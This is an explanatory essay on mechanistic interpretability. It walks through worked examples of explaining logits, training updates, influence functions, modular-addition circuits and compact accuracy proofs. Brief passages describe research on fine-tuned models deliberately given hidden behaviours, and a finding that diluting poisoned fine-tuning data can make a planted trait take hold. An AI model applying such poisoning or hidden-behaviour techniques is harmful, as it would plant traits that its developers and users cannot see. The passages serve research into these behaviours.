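The same applies to why GPT-2 small prefers "Mary". A component that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally helps explain why "Mary" beat "the", but not why it beat "John". The trace does not show which comparison someone has in mind, but once they choose one, they can use the trace to subtract one logit from the other and find the contributions that differ.

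James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) adds that an explanation should show what would have happened if the causes had been different. In the two-number model, some changes make B the more likely token and others don't:

| Change | Logits of A and B | More likely token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 and 0.5 | A |
| Neuron's activation set to 0 | 1 and 2 | B |
| Stream starts as (1, 0.5) | 1 and 0.5 | A |
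| Stream starts as (0, 2) | 2 and 1 | A |
| Stream starts as (0, 0.5) | 0 and 0.5 | B |

In the original pass, A would not have won without the neuron, which got most of its input from the second number in the stream. Yet lowering that number from 2 to 0.5 still leaves A ahead. The neuron switches off, but B also loses most of its logit, so A can win without the neuron. The original trace doesn't include this alternative pass, and the result is hard to guess from the numbers. Someone with the weights can calculate it, but only after thinking to ask what lowering the number would do.

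Stephen Yablo's *Mental Causation* (1992) addresses how detailed a cause should be. A pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet colour was enough to make it peck, but it would have pecked at any other shade of red too, so the triangle's redness is a better candidate for the cause. Yablo calls this principle *proportionality*, meaning that the cause should include what the effect required and no more.

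If the stream starts at (1, 2) and the neuron's activation is a, A's logit is 1 + 2a and B's is 2 − a, so A wins whenever the activation is above 1/3. The proportional cause of A's win is therefore "the activation was above 1/3", which is as specific as it needs to be. "The activation was 1.5" is too specific, and "the neuron was active" is too general, because an activation of 0.2 would give logits of 1.4 and 1.8, and B would win. But the proportional cause of A's logit being exactly 4 is that the activation was 1.5, so proportionality doesn't always favour the more abstract explanation.

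#### Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr described three levels at which one can understand an information-processing system. The *computational* level covers what the system computes and why, the *algorithmic* level how it represents the information and what procedure it follows, and the *implementation* level how a physical device carries this out.

| Level | Domino computer | Haiku 3.5 adding 36 and 59 |
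|---|---|---|
| Computational | Tests whether a number is prime | Finds the sum |
| Algorithmic | Tries possible divisors | Combines an estimate of the size with the last digit |
| Implementation | Dominoes fall and stand up again | Chips multiply matrices |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi place the straightforward explanation at the implementation level, where researchers already know essentially everything about a neural network. They want explanations at the other two levels. To be faithful, such an explanation must match the model's intermediate steps as well as its final output. A textbook method that always gave the same sums as Haiku would not be faithful, because its intermediate steps differ from Haiku's.

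The higher levels are also necessary for describing mistakes. If a model gives the wrong capital for a country, every multiplication in its trace can still be correct, and the trace proves that output as rigorously as it would a right answer. Calling the answer wrong requires an account of what the model was supposed to compute. To find where the error began, a researcher also needs to know what the activations represent.

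Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three conditions for an activation to represent a property. The activation must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the activation must be able to misrepresent the property. The Dallas experiment is a good example of misrepresentation, because the model answered as if Dallas were in California after the researchers replaced the Texas features with the California ones. A number that is merely the correct result of a formula can't misrepresent anything in this way.

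### The defence of the trace

Peter Railton's *Probability, Explanation, and Information* (1981) gives defenders of detailed explanations a useful idea, the *ideal explanatory text*. Every event has one, and it describes all of the event's causes, how they led to the event, and why the relevant laws hold. Nobody writes the whole text. An ordinary explanation gives information about part of it, and the listener's interests determine which part.

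This view reconciles the competing demands by treating the answers to them as excerpts or consequences of the full text. A contrast selects some of the causes, a what-if question concerns the laws that connect them, and a proportional cause is a summary that omits details that make no difference. Interpretability researchers have an unusual advantage over other scientists because they can record a large part of the text for a single forward pass.

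A stronger version of the defence is that people need high-level explanations only because their minds are limited, so someone who could follow every particle would not need the geometry of the peg. Hofstadter partly agrees. He says that people have to simplify drastically, but he also thinks that simplifying is how they find out what matters.

The two-number model provides a test of this stronger claim. If the stream starts as (x, y) and the neuron is active, A's logit is

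$$x + 2(0.5x + y - 1) = 2(x + y) - 2$$

The logit is therefore 4 whenever the neuron is active and the two starting numbers add up to 3. With a start of (0, 3), for example, the activation is 2 instead of 1.5, but the logit is still 4. Nothing in the trace for (1, 2) indicates this rule. Even a reader with unlimited patience would learn something about the model that wasn't in the trace by working out the rule from the weights, so the rule is more than a convenient shortcut.

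Defenders of the trace therefore have to concede that following one run doesn't reveal the patterns that connect it to other runs, and that the trace is only a small part of Railton's text. The trace omits the individual products, the running totals, the physical state of the chips and the causes of the weights. Anyone who calls it complete has decided that those details don't matter for the question.

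Their critics must also concede that a high-level explanation is only as good as its match with the lower level, as the faulty domino computer shows, and that detailed records often expose a false one. A short explanation also might not exist. The formula for A's logit simplifies because the model has only one neuron, and the combined effect of thousands of neurons may not simplify in the same way.

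The amount of detail an explanation needs also depends on its purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a neural network "at a given scale of precision". Someone who wants to guarantee that a model is safe may need far more detail than someone who wants to steer it roughly in the right direction. The choice of explanation therefore depends on people's goals, but a poor explanation doesn't become true because it serves someone's purpose.

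### Why is A's logit 4?

Even in the two-number model, this question can mean several things. To make a functional answer possible, suppose that A is a full stop and B is the word "and". Also suppose that the first number in the stream measures how complete the sentence sounds, and the second measures how long it is.

| Kind of answer | Example | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetical | The stream supplied 1 and the neuron added 3 | The trace and the weights |
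| Contrastive | The full stop beat "and" because the activation was above 1/3 | A comparison as well |
| Functional | The neuron helps to end sentences that are getting long | Tests on many inputs, and a description of the task |
| Historical | Training gave the neuron this writing vector | A record of the training |

The arithmetical answer is complete for someone who wants to check the number. Adding talk of sentences wouldn't make the sum any more certain.

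The contrastive answer depends on what the logit of 4 is compared with. Without the neuron, the logit would have been 1, so the neuron accounts for the whole difference of 3. Compared with 0.2, the value for the start (0.2, 0.8), the neuron accounts for 3 of the difference and the starting stream for 0.8. These answers are consistent, but a list of "the causes of the logit" could easily make them seem contradictory.

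The functional answer is the most informative about new inputs, but also the easiest to get wrong. The earlier changes to the stream show that, with the same first number, a short sentence would also have ended in a full stop. A reader who knew what the neuron does might still wrongly say that the model chose a full stop because the sentence was long. The neuron mattered because length also raised the logit of "and", and the neuron more than cancelled that effect. Testing a single neuron isn't enough to discover this, because the explanation involves two effects of length.

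"Function" can also mean either what the neuron contributes now or why it is there. Researchers can test the first by changing the neuron's activation. The second is the sense a biologist uses in saying that the heart is for pumping blood. Claiming this kind of function for a neuron in a trained network requires evidence that ending long sentences reduced the model's errors during training, and that the neuron developed as a result. The neuron's current effect is not enough evidence, because a neuron could have a useful effect that played no part in how it formed.

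Here the functional answer depends on the historical one. The neuron adds 2 to A's logit for each unit of activation because the first number in its writing vector is 2. That 2 is a premise of the derivation, and neither the trace nor the finished weights contain a reason for it. Somebody chose the number if the model is invented, while the corresponding numbers in GPT-2 came from training.

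## How training accounts for the weights

A trained model's weight, such as the 2 in the writing vector of the neuron in the worked example, results from a long series of small adjustments. Its final value depends on the training text and its order, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), the architecture, the random starting values, and the rule for changing the weights.

### The update rule

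To train a language model, a program runs it on existing text and compares its predictions with the tokens that actually come next. If the model gives the actual next token a probability of $p$, the loss at that position is

$$\ell = -\ln p$$

The loss is zero for a certain and correct prediction, and about 3.5 if the model gave the actual token only 3 per cent. The program then calculates the gradient, which is how fast the average loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

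$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla L_t(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the list of all the weights after $t$ updates, $L_t$ is the average loss on the next batch of text, and $\eta$ is a small number called the learning rate.

In the two-number model, the start (1, 2) gave token A a probability of 97 per cent. Suppose the training text continues with B. The gradient for each logit is the token's probability, minus 1 if that token came next, so it is 0.97 for A and −0.97 for B. The neuron's activation of 1.5 multiplies its writing vector, so the gradient for that vector is 1.5 × (0.97, −0.97), or about (1.46, −1.46). With a learning rate of 0.1, the writing vector changes from (2, −1) to (1.85, −0.85). If the text had continued with A, the vector would have changed only to (2.004, −1.004), because the prediction was already nearly right.

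The standard method, Adam, uses a modified version of this rule. Leaving out a correction that matters mostly in the first few steps, it is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon}$$

where $m_t$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $v_t$ is a running average of the gradient's square, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

### A log of every update

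With the simpler rule, the final weights are the starting weights plus the sum of all the changes:

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla L_t(\theta_t)$$

A program could log every change that training makes to the weights. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) puts the training text of the original GPT-2 models at about 10 billion tokens. If each update uses half a million tokens, one pass through this text takes 20,000 updates. Each update changes GPT-2 small's 124 million weights, which makes about 2.5 trillion changes in total. Each change also depends on forward passes, whose activations come to about 370,000 numbers per token at the maximum prompt length. For the whole text, that would be 3.7 quadrillion numbers, more than a billion times as many as in the trace of the ten-token prompt about the fox.

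This log would explain a weight the way the trace explains a logit. Every entry follows from a known formula, but none has a label. A reader could confirm that 20,000 changes add up to the right total and still not learn that the neuron now helps end long sentences.

Like the trace, the log is redundant, because anyone with the code, the text and the starting values could recompute it, apart from rounding differences. The code is only a few pages long, and some researchers think it is the part of a neural network that people can understand.

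### The argument from compactness

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, wanted to know what neuroscientists could learn from artificial networks. Researchers can inspect every part of such a network, yet the two authors felt that nobody could say how one recognises a cat. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. As far as anyone knows, people understand a system only if they can describe it compactly.
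2. A network that performs well in a complicated domain has to absorb a great deal of detail about that domain, and most of this detail can't be compressed.
3. A trained network of this kind therefore probably has no compact description, so people can't understand it.
4. The architecture, the loss and the learning rule do have compact descriptions, so people can understand those.

One of their examples of incompressible detail is what adults know about balloons. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and a famous song is about red ones. No general principle implies these facts, so a system has to store them more or less one by one.

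Lillicrap and Kording also compare two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules can't lose. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go. Writers of instruction books have long tried to distil the game, largely without success, and Lillicrap and Kording expect that after any small number of rules, the remaining ones would still add a lot. If they're right, a network that plays Go well has to be complicated because good play is complicated.

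The number of possible games, which Lillicrap and Kording cite, is weak evidence that Go has no short strategy. In Nim, players take objects from heaps, and the number of possible games grows with the number of heaps, but one short rule about the heap sizes always gives perfect play. Better evidence is that people have searched for a short strategy for Go and failed to find one. Lillicrap and Kording give similar evidence for image recognition. When they wrote, researchers had not managed to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, much below 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the compressed networks were unreadable.

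An explanation of one answer may be short even if the whole network is incompressible, as with the agreement circuit. For example, everything Llama has stored about balloons is irrelevant to whether it outputs "is" or "are".

The learning rule also can't explain a difference between two models that share it. If two models trained with Adam and the same loss name different capitals for Texas, neither Adam nor the loss is the reason. The training recipe and the text together don't determine every detail either, since changing only the random seed changed which coordinates grew largest in Pythia.

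The recipe explains what networks have in common better than it explains one model's answer. It helps account for outlier coordinates, for example, whose main suspected cause is the Adam optimizer. Lillicrap and Kording value this kind of knowledge because it lets people change the recipe and build other networks, whereas a finished set of weights is of little use beyond its own task. To explain one model's answer, a researcher usually also needs the training data, which Lillicrap and Kording regard as the part that can't be communicated.

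They concede that someone may eventually find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks, one good enough for people to write a strong image classifier or Go player directly, without training. Researchers have since explained some small models completely, and Cammarata describes his retrained version of InceptionV1 as the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. These results are encouraging, but feeling that you mostly understand a network is a much weaker standard than being able to write it by hand.

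### Why Claude answered in Russian

A flaw in a training set can be easy to state, even though the set may be too large for anyone to take in. Versions of Claude Opus 4.6 saved early in training sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated this using descriptions from their natural language autoencoder. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the descriptions indicated that the user's first language was Russian, not English.

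The word "vodka" in the prompt probably doesn't explain why the model answered in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne". The team then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions named the coming language well before the model used it and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

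This led the team to suspect that someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. They later found training examples like this. Training on them would reward a model for guessing the writer's original language from small cues in the English, so the behaviour was reasonable given the faulty data.

The descriptions suggest what the model represented in that conversation, and the data explains why this led to a reply in Russian. The match is good evidence because the team predicted the flaw before finding it, though retraining the model without the faulty examples would be a more direct test. Such investigations have become more important to Anthropic. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) lists finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour among the team's main aims.

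### How neurons grow and change jobs

Training history can also explain a single neuron, such as the one that Cammarata watched extend from "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself". The update rule makes this sort of growth plausible. If $g$ is the gradient for the stream that the neuron writes to, and $x$ is the stream it reads, the gradient for its reading vector is

$$\sigma'(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b)\,(w_{\text{out}} \cdot g)\,x$$

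The factor $\sigma'$ is the slope of the neuron's curve. For ReLU, the slope is zero whenever the neuron is inactive, so an example can change the neuron only if the neuron already responds to it. In the two-number model, for instance, training on the start (0.2, 0.8) would not change the reading or writing vector. Smoother curves weaken this limit but don't remove it. A neuron that detects "iy" already responds to "diy", and if earlier layers give "diy" and "do it yourself" similar vectors, it may soon respond weakly to the full phrase.

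Cammarata saw similar growth when he retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and followed the least interpretable neurons he could find. They came to respond to neighbouring categories rather than unrelated ones. Tracking a neuron through training gives better evidence of how it came to respond to a mixture of categories than inspecting it afterward, but doesn't establish that each added category reduced the model's errors.

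*Fine-tuning* is the further training of an already trained model on a narrower set of examples. Its effects on the weights are easier to trace because researchers can compare the fine-tuned model with the original. Shone and Dunlap took fine-tuned models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours and compared each neuron with its earlier version. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. If so, we need pretraining to explain what the neurons do and fine-tuning to explain why the model uses them in a new way.

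Other comparisons mostly support this. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on specialised subjects barely changed which neurons were active in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 models. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), about 3 per cent of neurons were specific to reasoning in both a base model and a version fine-tuned to reason.

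*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) does not necessarily conflict with the other results, although it found that fine-tuning changed which neurons were most relevant to a task. It selected the 200 most relevant neurons for each of three tasks in two small models, before and after the models were fine-tuned to follow instructions. Only 8 to 29 per cent of the neurons were on both lists, but a neuron can keep its function and still drop off a list when others become more important to the task. The overlap is also far above chance. In the smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, two random sets of 200 neurons from the last three layers would share fewer than two on average, and the lists shared between 17 and 39.

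### Estimating which examples mattered

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to guess what the faulty data looked like before they could search for it. *Influence functions* are meant to find the responsible examples directly. The influence of a training example $z$ on a query $z'$ is how much the loss on $z'$ would change if the model were retrained without $z$. Measuring this would require a complete retraining for every example, so researchers estimate it instead.

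Suppose training has reached weights at which the average loss is as low as possible, so its gradient is zero. If we reduce the importance of $z$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the lowest point moves by approximately

$$\Delta\theta = \varepsilon\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z)$$

The matrix $H$, called the *Hessian*, records how the gradient of the average loss changes as the weights change. Multiplying this shift by the query's gradient gives the change in the query's loss. Without the factor $\varepsilon$, the result is the influence score:

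$$I(z, z') = \nabla \ell(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z)$$

If the score is positive, removing $z$ would make the model worse at the query, so $z$ helped.

For example, a model with one weight $\theta$ might always predict $\theta$, with a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$ on each training number $z$. Its training data is ten numbers with an average of 3, one of which is 6. The best weight is 3, and $H$ is 1. At that weight, the gradient for the 6 is −3. Removing the 6 removes its one-tenth share of the average loss, so the formula predicts that the weight will fall by 0.3. For a query of 5, whose gradient is −2, the predicted rise in loss is 0.6. Actual retraining gives a weight of 2.67 and a rise of 0.72, so the estimate has the right direction and roughly the right size.

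Language models don't meet the assumptions behind this calculation. Training usually stops before the loss reaches its lowest point, and the loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions, so $H$ may have no usable inverse. The usual fixes change what the score measures. $H$ also has about 15 quadrillion entries for GPT-2 small, so researchers use approximations. GradSim ignores $H$ and compares the two gradients directly, TrackStar estimates $H$ from how gradients vary together, and K-FAC estimates it layer by layer from smaller matrices.

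Sindlinger and colleagues tested these three methods on models of GPT-2's design that they trained themselves. They first removed every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a grammatical pattern, and trained one model with those sentences and one without. They kept the queries that only the model with the full data got right. Then they ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version of a query than an incorrect one, and checked how many of the top ten had the property:

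| Property | Correct and incorrect version | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% |
| Facts | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% |

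K-FAC was the best method for grammar, and TrackStar was the best for facts. BM25, a standard search method that ranks texts by shared words, got 100 per cent for reflexive pronouns and matched the best influence method for questions. It did worse on the rest.

Not all of the low scores come from errors in the methods. A sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts in the model trained on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of K-FAC's top sentences mentioned only one of the two relevant names, and 19 per cent mentioned both. The researchers had removed many sentences with only one name before training the second model, so some of the apparent misses may have mattered. Other misses look like flaws in the method. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." ranked highly, probably because the scoring gives extra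 weight to a name in a very short text.

A more direct test is to remove the high-scoring sentences and retrain. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) did this for 15 grammatical patterns, removing influential sentences that did not contain the pattern itself. Accuracy fell more than it did when the same number of random sentences was removed, so the scores identify text that affects accuracy, at least for groups of sentences and small models. The retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours, which shows why people want an estimate.

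The evidence is less encouraging for larger models and single facts. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Ruis and colleagues studied models with 7 and 35 billion weights, and found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential documents in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. The conclusion can also depend on the choice of method, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

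Even a perfect estimate of each example's individual influence could mislead. If two documents contain the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, although removing both would leave the model without it. Examples can also interact in less obvious ways. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that small models trained only on examples associated with a trait, such as speaking German, did not acquire it, but did when the training set also included similar examples without the trait. An example's influence therefore depends on the rest of the training set, so the same text could strongly affect one model and barely affect another.

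## Computations that have been explained from start to finish

Lillicrap and Kording argued that a network trained on a complicated task probably has no compact description. Networks trained on simple tasks may still have one, and researchers have explained several of these networks almost completely.

Suppose a network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs the remainder after division by 113. The explanation that it adds the numbers and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more is short and correct for all 12,769 pairs, but it would fit any network that performs this task. The traces of all 12,769 runs include every internal value, but they are far longer than the list of the network's weights. A complete explanation must hold for every input, match the values inside the network as well as the outputs, and be much shorter than the traces.

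### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer on this task in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The model has one layer with four attention heads and 512 neurons, a stream of 128 numbers, no normalisation, and about 227,000 weights. The input is $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, and the model gives its answer at the equals sign.

This kind of addition wraps around, as on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. The network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles:

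1. The embedding turns $a$ into the cosine and sine of the angle $\theta = w_k a$, and $b$ into those of $\varphi = w_k b$. Here $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. The network uses several frequencies at once.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these values into the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

$$\cos(\theta + \varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi$$

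$$\sin(\theta + \varphi) = \sin\theta\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\sin\varphi$$

3. The output weights compare the summed angle with $\psi = w_k c$, the angle of each possible answer $c$:

$$\cos(\theta + \varphi - \psi) = \cos(\theta + \varphi)\cos\psi + \sin(\theta + \varphi)\sin\psi$$

4. The logit of $c$ is a weighted sum of these cosines over the frequencies:

$$z_c \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

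The third step doesn't need to multiply one activation by another, because $\cos\psi$ and $\sin\psi$ are the same for every input and can be stored in the weights. Each cosine in the last step reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer.

For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which leaves a remainder of 37 when divided by 113. At frequency 14, each step from one number to the next is 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6 degrees. After removing whole turns, 100 is at 140.2 degrees and 50 is at 70.1. The angles add up to 210.3 degrees, which is also the angle for 37, so the cosine for 37 is 1.

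One frequency isn't enough, however. Eight steps of 44.6 degrees come to nearly a full turn, so 45 is almost at the same angle as 37. The network Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail uses five frequencies:

| Frequency | Cosine for 37 | Cosine for 45 | Cosine for 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
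| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| **Total** | **5** | **1.40** | **2.59** |

If all five cosines had equal weight, no wrong answer would score higher than the answer 53, which would get about half the right answer's total.

The second step is the hardest for a network, because it requires products such as $\cos\theta\cos\varphi$, and a ReLU neuron can only approximate the product of its inputs. ReLU of a sum $x + y$ is half of $(x + y) + |x + y|$, and $|x + y|$ has roughly the same shape as $(x + y)^2$, whose expansion contains the term $2xy$. Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Two of the attention heads also computed approximate products, and the other two made the embeddings larger.

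### The evidence, and what was left over

If the network uses these identities, particular combinations of its neurons should equal multiples of $\cos(\theta + \varphi)$ and $\sin(\theta + \varphi)$. There are ten such combinations, two per frequency. At frequency 14, the main terms of the cosine combination were

$$44.6\cos\theta\cos\varphi - 43.6\sin\theta\sin\varphi$$

The identity requires the two coefficients to be equal, and they nearly are. Across the ten combinations, the predicted function accounted for 93.2 to 98.2 per cent of the variance.

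The team then replaced or removed parts of the computation and measured the loss:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| 433 neurons replaced by their quadratic formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Only the ten combinations of neurons kept | 0.00000012 |
| Logits replaced by the five weighted cosines | 0.00000005 |
| The ten combinations removed | 5.27 |

Giving every answer the same probability would produce a loss of 4.73, so the network does worse than guessing without the ten combinations. It does slightly better than normal when it has only those combinations. This is very strong evidence that the algorithm produces the right answers.

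The explanation still doesn't account for every number in the trace. The quadratic formulas fit the other 79 neurons less well, the five cosines leave 5 per cent of the variance in the logits unexplained, and the embedding contains a sixth frequency that later parts of the network hardly use. Nanda and colleagues reasonably write that they fully reverse-engineered the algorithm, but the trained network also contains a remainder that slightly worsens its predictions.

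Knowing the algorithm also helped the team explain *grokking*, a delayed improvement on examples the network wasn't trained on. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the pairs. It soon got all of those right but failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it quickly learned to answer nearly all of them. The team tracked how well the network could do with only the five frequencies and found that the circular method had been growing since about pass 1,400, while the network still relied partly on memorised answers. *Weight decay*, a training rule that constantly shrinks all weights, favoured the circular method because that method needed smaller weights. The sudden improvement came as the network lost the memorised answers.

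The team found broadly similar results with other random seeds, other primes and deeper networks. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a network trained with different settings can learn to add by a different mechanism.

Multiplication with remainders seemed much harder to explain. Earlier analyses found that networks trained on it used all frequencies instead of a few, which suggested a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this impression came from looking for the wrong kind of frequency. The network turns multiplication into addition using *discrete logarithms*, which number the non-zero remainders by powers of a suitable base. With remainders after division by 7, for example, 3 is a suitable base:

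| Power of 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

When numbers are replaced by their remainders after division by 7, 2 equals 3² and 4 equals 3⁴. To multiply 2 by 4, one adds the powers 2 and 4 to get 3⁶, which equals 1. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 8 leaves a remainder of 1. When the analysis orders the numbers by their powers of 3, only a few frequencies remain and the neurons group clearly by frequency. A computation that looks very complicated may therefore be simple when described differently.

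### A transformer that fits on a page

Finding circles in a stream of 128 numbers takes a mathematical transformation. Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, avoided this by training a transformer whose stream has only two numbers, so every vector in it is a point on a flat plot.

One model reads up to eight tokens, each a number from 0 to 10 or a plus sign. After a plus sign, it must output the most recent even number. Any token may follow a number. The model has one attention head and an MLP of 32 neurons, and training takes 10 to 15 minutes on a laptop. Its error rate after plus signs fell from about 90 per cent to nearly zero.

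There are only 96 combinations of token and position, so Mahajne and Moldwin could plot all of them. The even numbers are well separated, while the odd ones are bunched together, presumably because the model never has to retrieve a particular odd number. The plus sign is far from both groups. The position vectors are arranged in order from first to last.

The model uses this arrangement in the sequence "4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +", for example. The query of the final plus sign has a larger dot product with the keys of even numbers than with those of odd ones, and among even numbers the dot product is larger for later positions. Most of the attention therefore goes to the 6, and the head's output is almost a copy of the 6's value vector. Adding this output to the stream moves the plus sign's point into a region of the plane where the rest of the model predicts 6. Each of the other even numbers has its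 own region in the same half of the plane. Points for ordinary digits end up in the other half, where the model doesn't strongly favour any single digit.

With a two-number stream, the arbitrary choice of coordinates does not matter, because rotating the stream turns the plots without changing any distances. There are about 430 million possible eight-token sequences, but each reaches the MLP as a point in the plane, so one map can show the prediction for every possible input to the MLP.

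But that map treats the MLP and the output layer as a single block. It shows which points lead to a 6 but not how the 32 neurons create the borders between regions. Mahajne and Moldwin claim near-complete interpretability only for the embeddings and attention, and they studied a single trained model. Their plots also can't prove that every sequence ends up on the correct side of a border.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

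In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove such guarantees. They trained 151 transformers, with different random seeds, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head, no MLP and a stream of 32 numbers. Their average accuracy is 99.92 per cent.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Its attention score rises by about 1.24 each time the number increases by 1, so 50 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 49. For the input 50, 30, 52, 49, the head gives about 90 per cent of its attention to 52, 8 per cent to 50 and 2 per cent to 49. The order of the numbers hardly matters, since removing the position-dependent part of the scores left the accuracy unchanged.

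This seems to explain the whole model in a sentence or two. To find out how much it really explains, the team used it to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy. Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain program never overestimates the accuracy of any model with this design. The second is a record of running that program on a particular model's weights. The record is by far the longer part, so the team measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the program. These are three of the 102 strategies they tried:

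| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | $2^{47}$, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | $2^{25}$, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | $2^{21}$, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The longest proof uses no understanding of the model. It amounts to going through the traces of all 16.8 million inputs, and each trace proves what the model outputs for one input.

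The second proof uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average, so if the model gives the right answer on certain simpler inputs, it must also give the right answer on mixtures of them. For the input (50, 30, 52, 49), the simpler inputs include (50, 50, 52, 49) and (30, 30, 52, 49). Each simpler input contains at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), so the proof has far fewer cases to check. It is about four million times shorter than the first proof, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower.

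The shortest proof in the table also relies on the pattern of attention. Small numbers get so little attention that the program can treat them as a group and assume the worst about what the head copies from them. The program also finds the worst case for different parts of the model separately, which can make the guarantee much too pessimistic. Suppose the right answer's lead is the sum of two parts, which are 5 and −3 for one input, and 2 and 0 for another. The lead is 2 in both cases, but a program that combines the worst value of each part gets 2 − 3 = −1, so it can't certify either input. Moving the predictable variation from one part to the other before looking for the worst cases reduces this problem, and raises the guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent.

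The drop from 99.92 to 70.2 per cent suggests that the simple explanation leaves out much of what makes these models reliable. Some of the loss comes from the proof technique, but the guarantees were also better for models that fitted the explanation more closely, even when the proofs were the same length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore see compact proofs as a general way to assess explanations. The bound measures accuracy and proof length measures simplicity. The bounds apply only to a model's outputs, so they don't directly test whether an explanation matches the model's internal values.

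#### Small errors that add up

Gross and colleagues couldn't make their proofs much shorter without losing the guarantee. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. One simple pattern, in which a token's score depends only on its size, describes the product of these matrices very well and is about 620 times stronger than the next pattern. But when the team simplified each matrix separately to save operations, the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

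Each simplification leaves a small error, and a proof has to use the largest total these errors could reach unless it includes a reason why the total is smaller. A hundred errors of size 1 add up to 100 if they all point the same way, but to about 10 if their directions are unrelated. In these models, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Multiplying the matrices would show how small the actual error is, but the proof was meant to avoid those operations.

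Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, the problem will probably be worse in models with many layers, and an explanation could be right about everything important without leading to a useful proof. They suggest settling for arguments about what typically happens instead of guarantees for the worst case.

### Training models to be readable

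All of these networks learned artificial tasks. In November 2025, OpenAI described *weight-sparse transformers*, which predict real computer code but have unusually few connections because training forces most of their weights to be exactly zero. Each neuron therefore reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the stream. The choice of coordinates also matters, because rotating the stream would turn many of the zeros into other numbers. Researchers can then look for the few connections behind a simple behaviour, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. However, a sparse model predicts text less well than an ordinary one of the same size.

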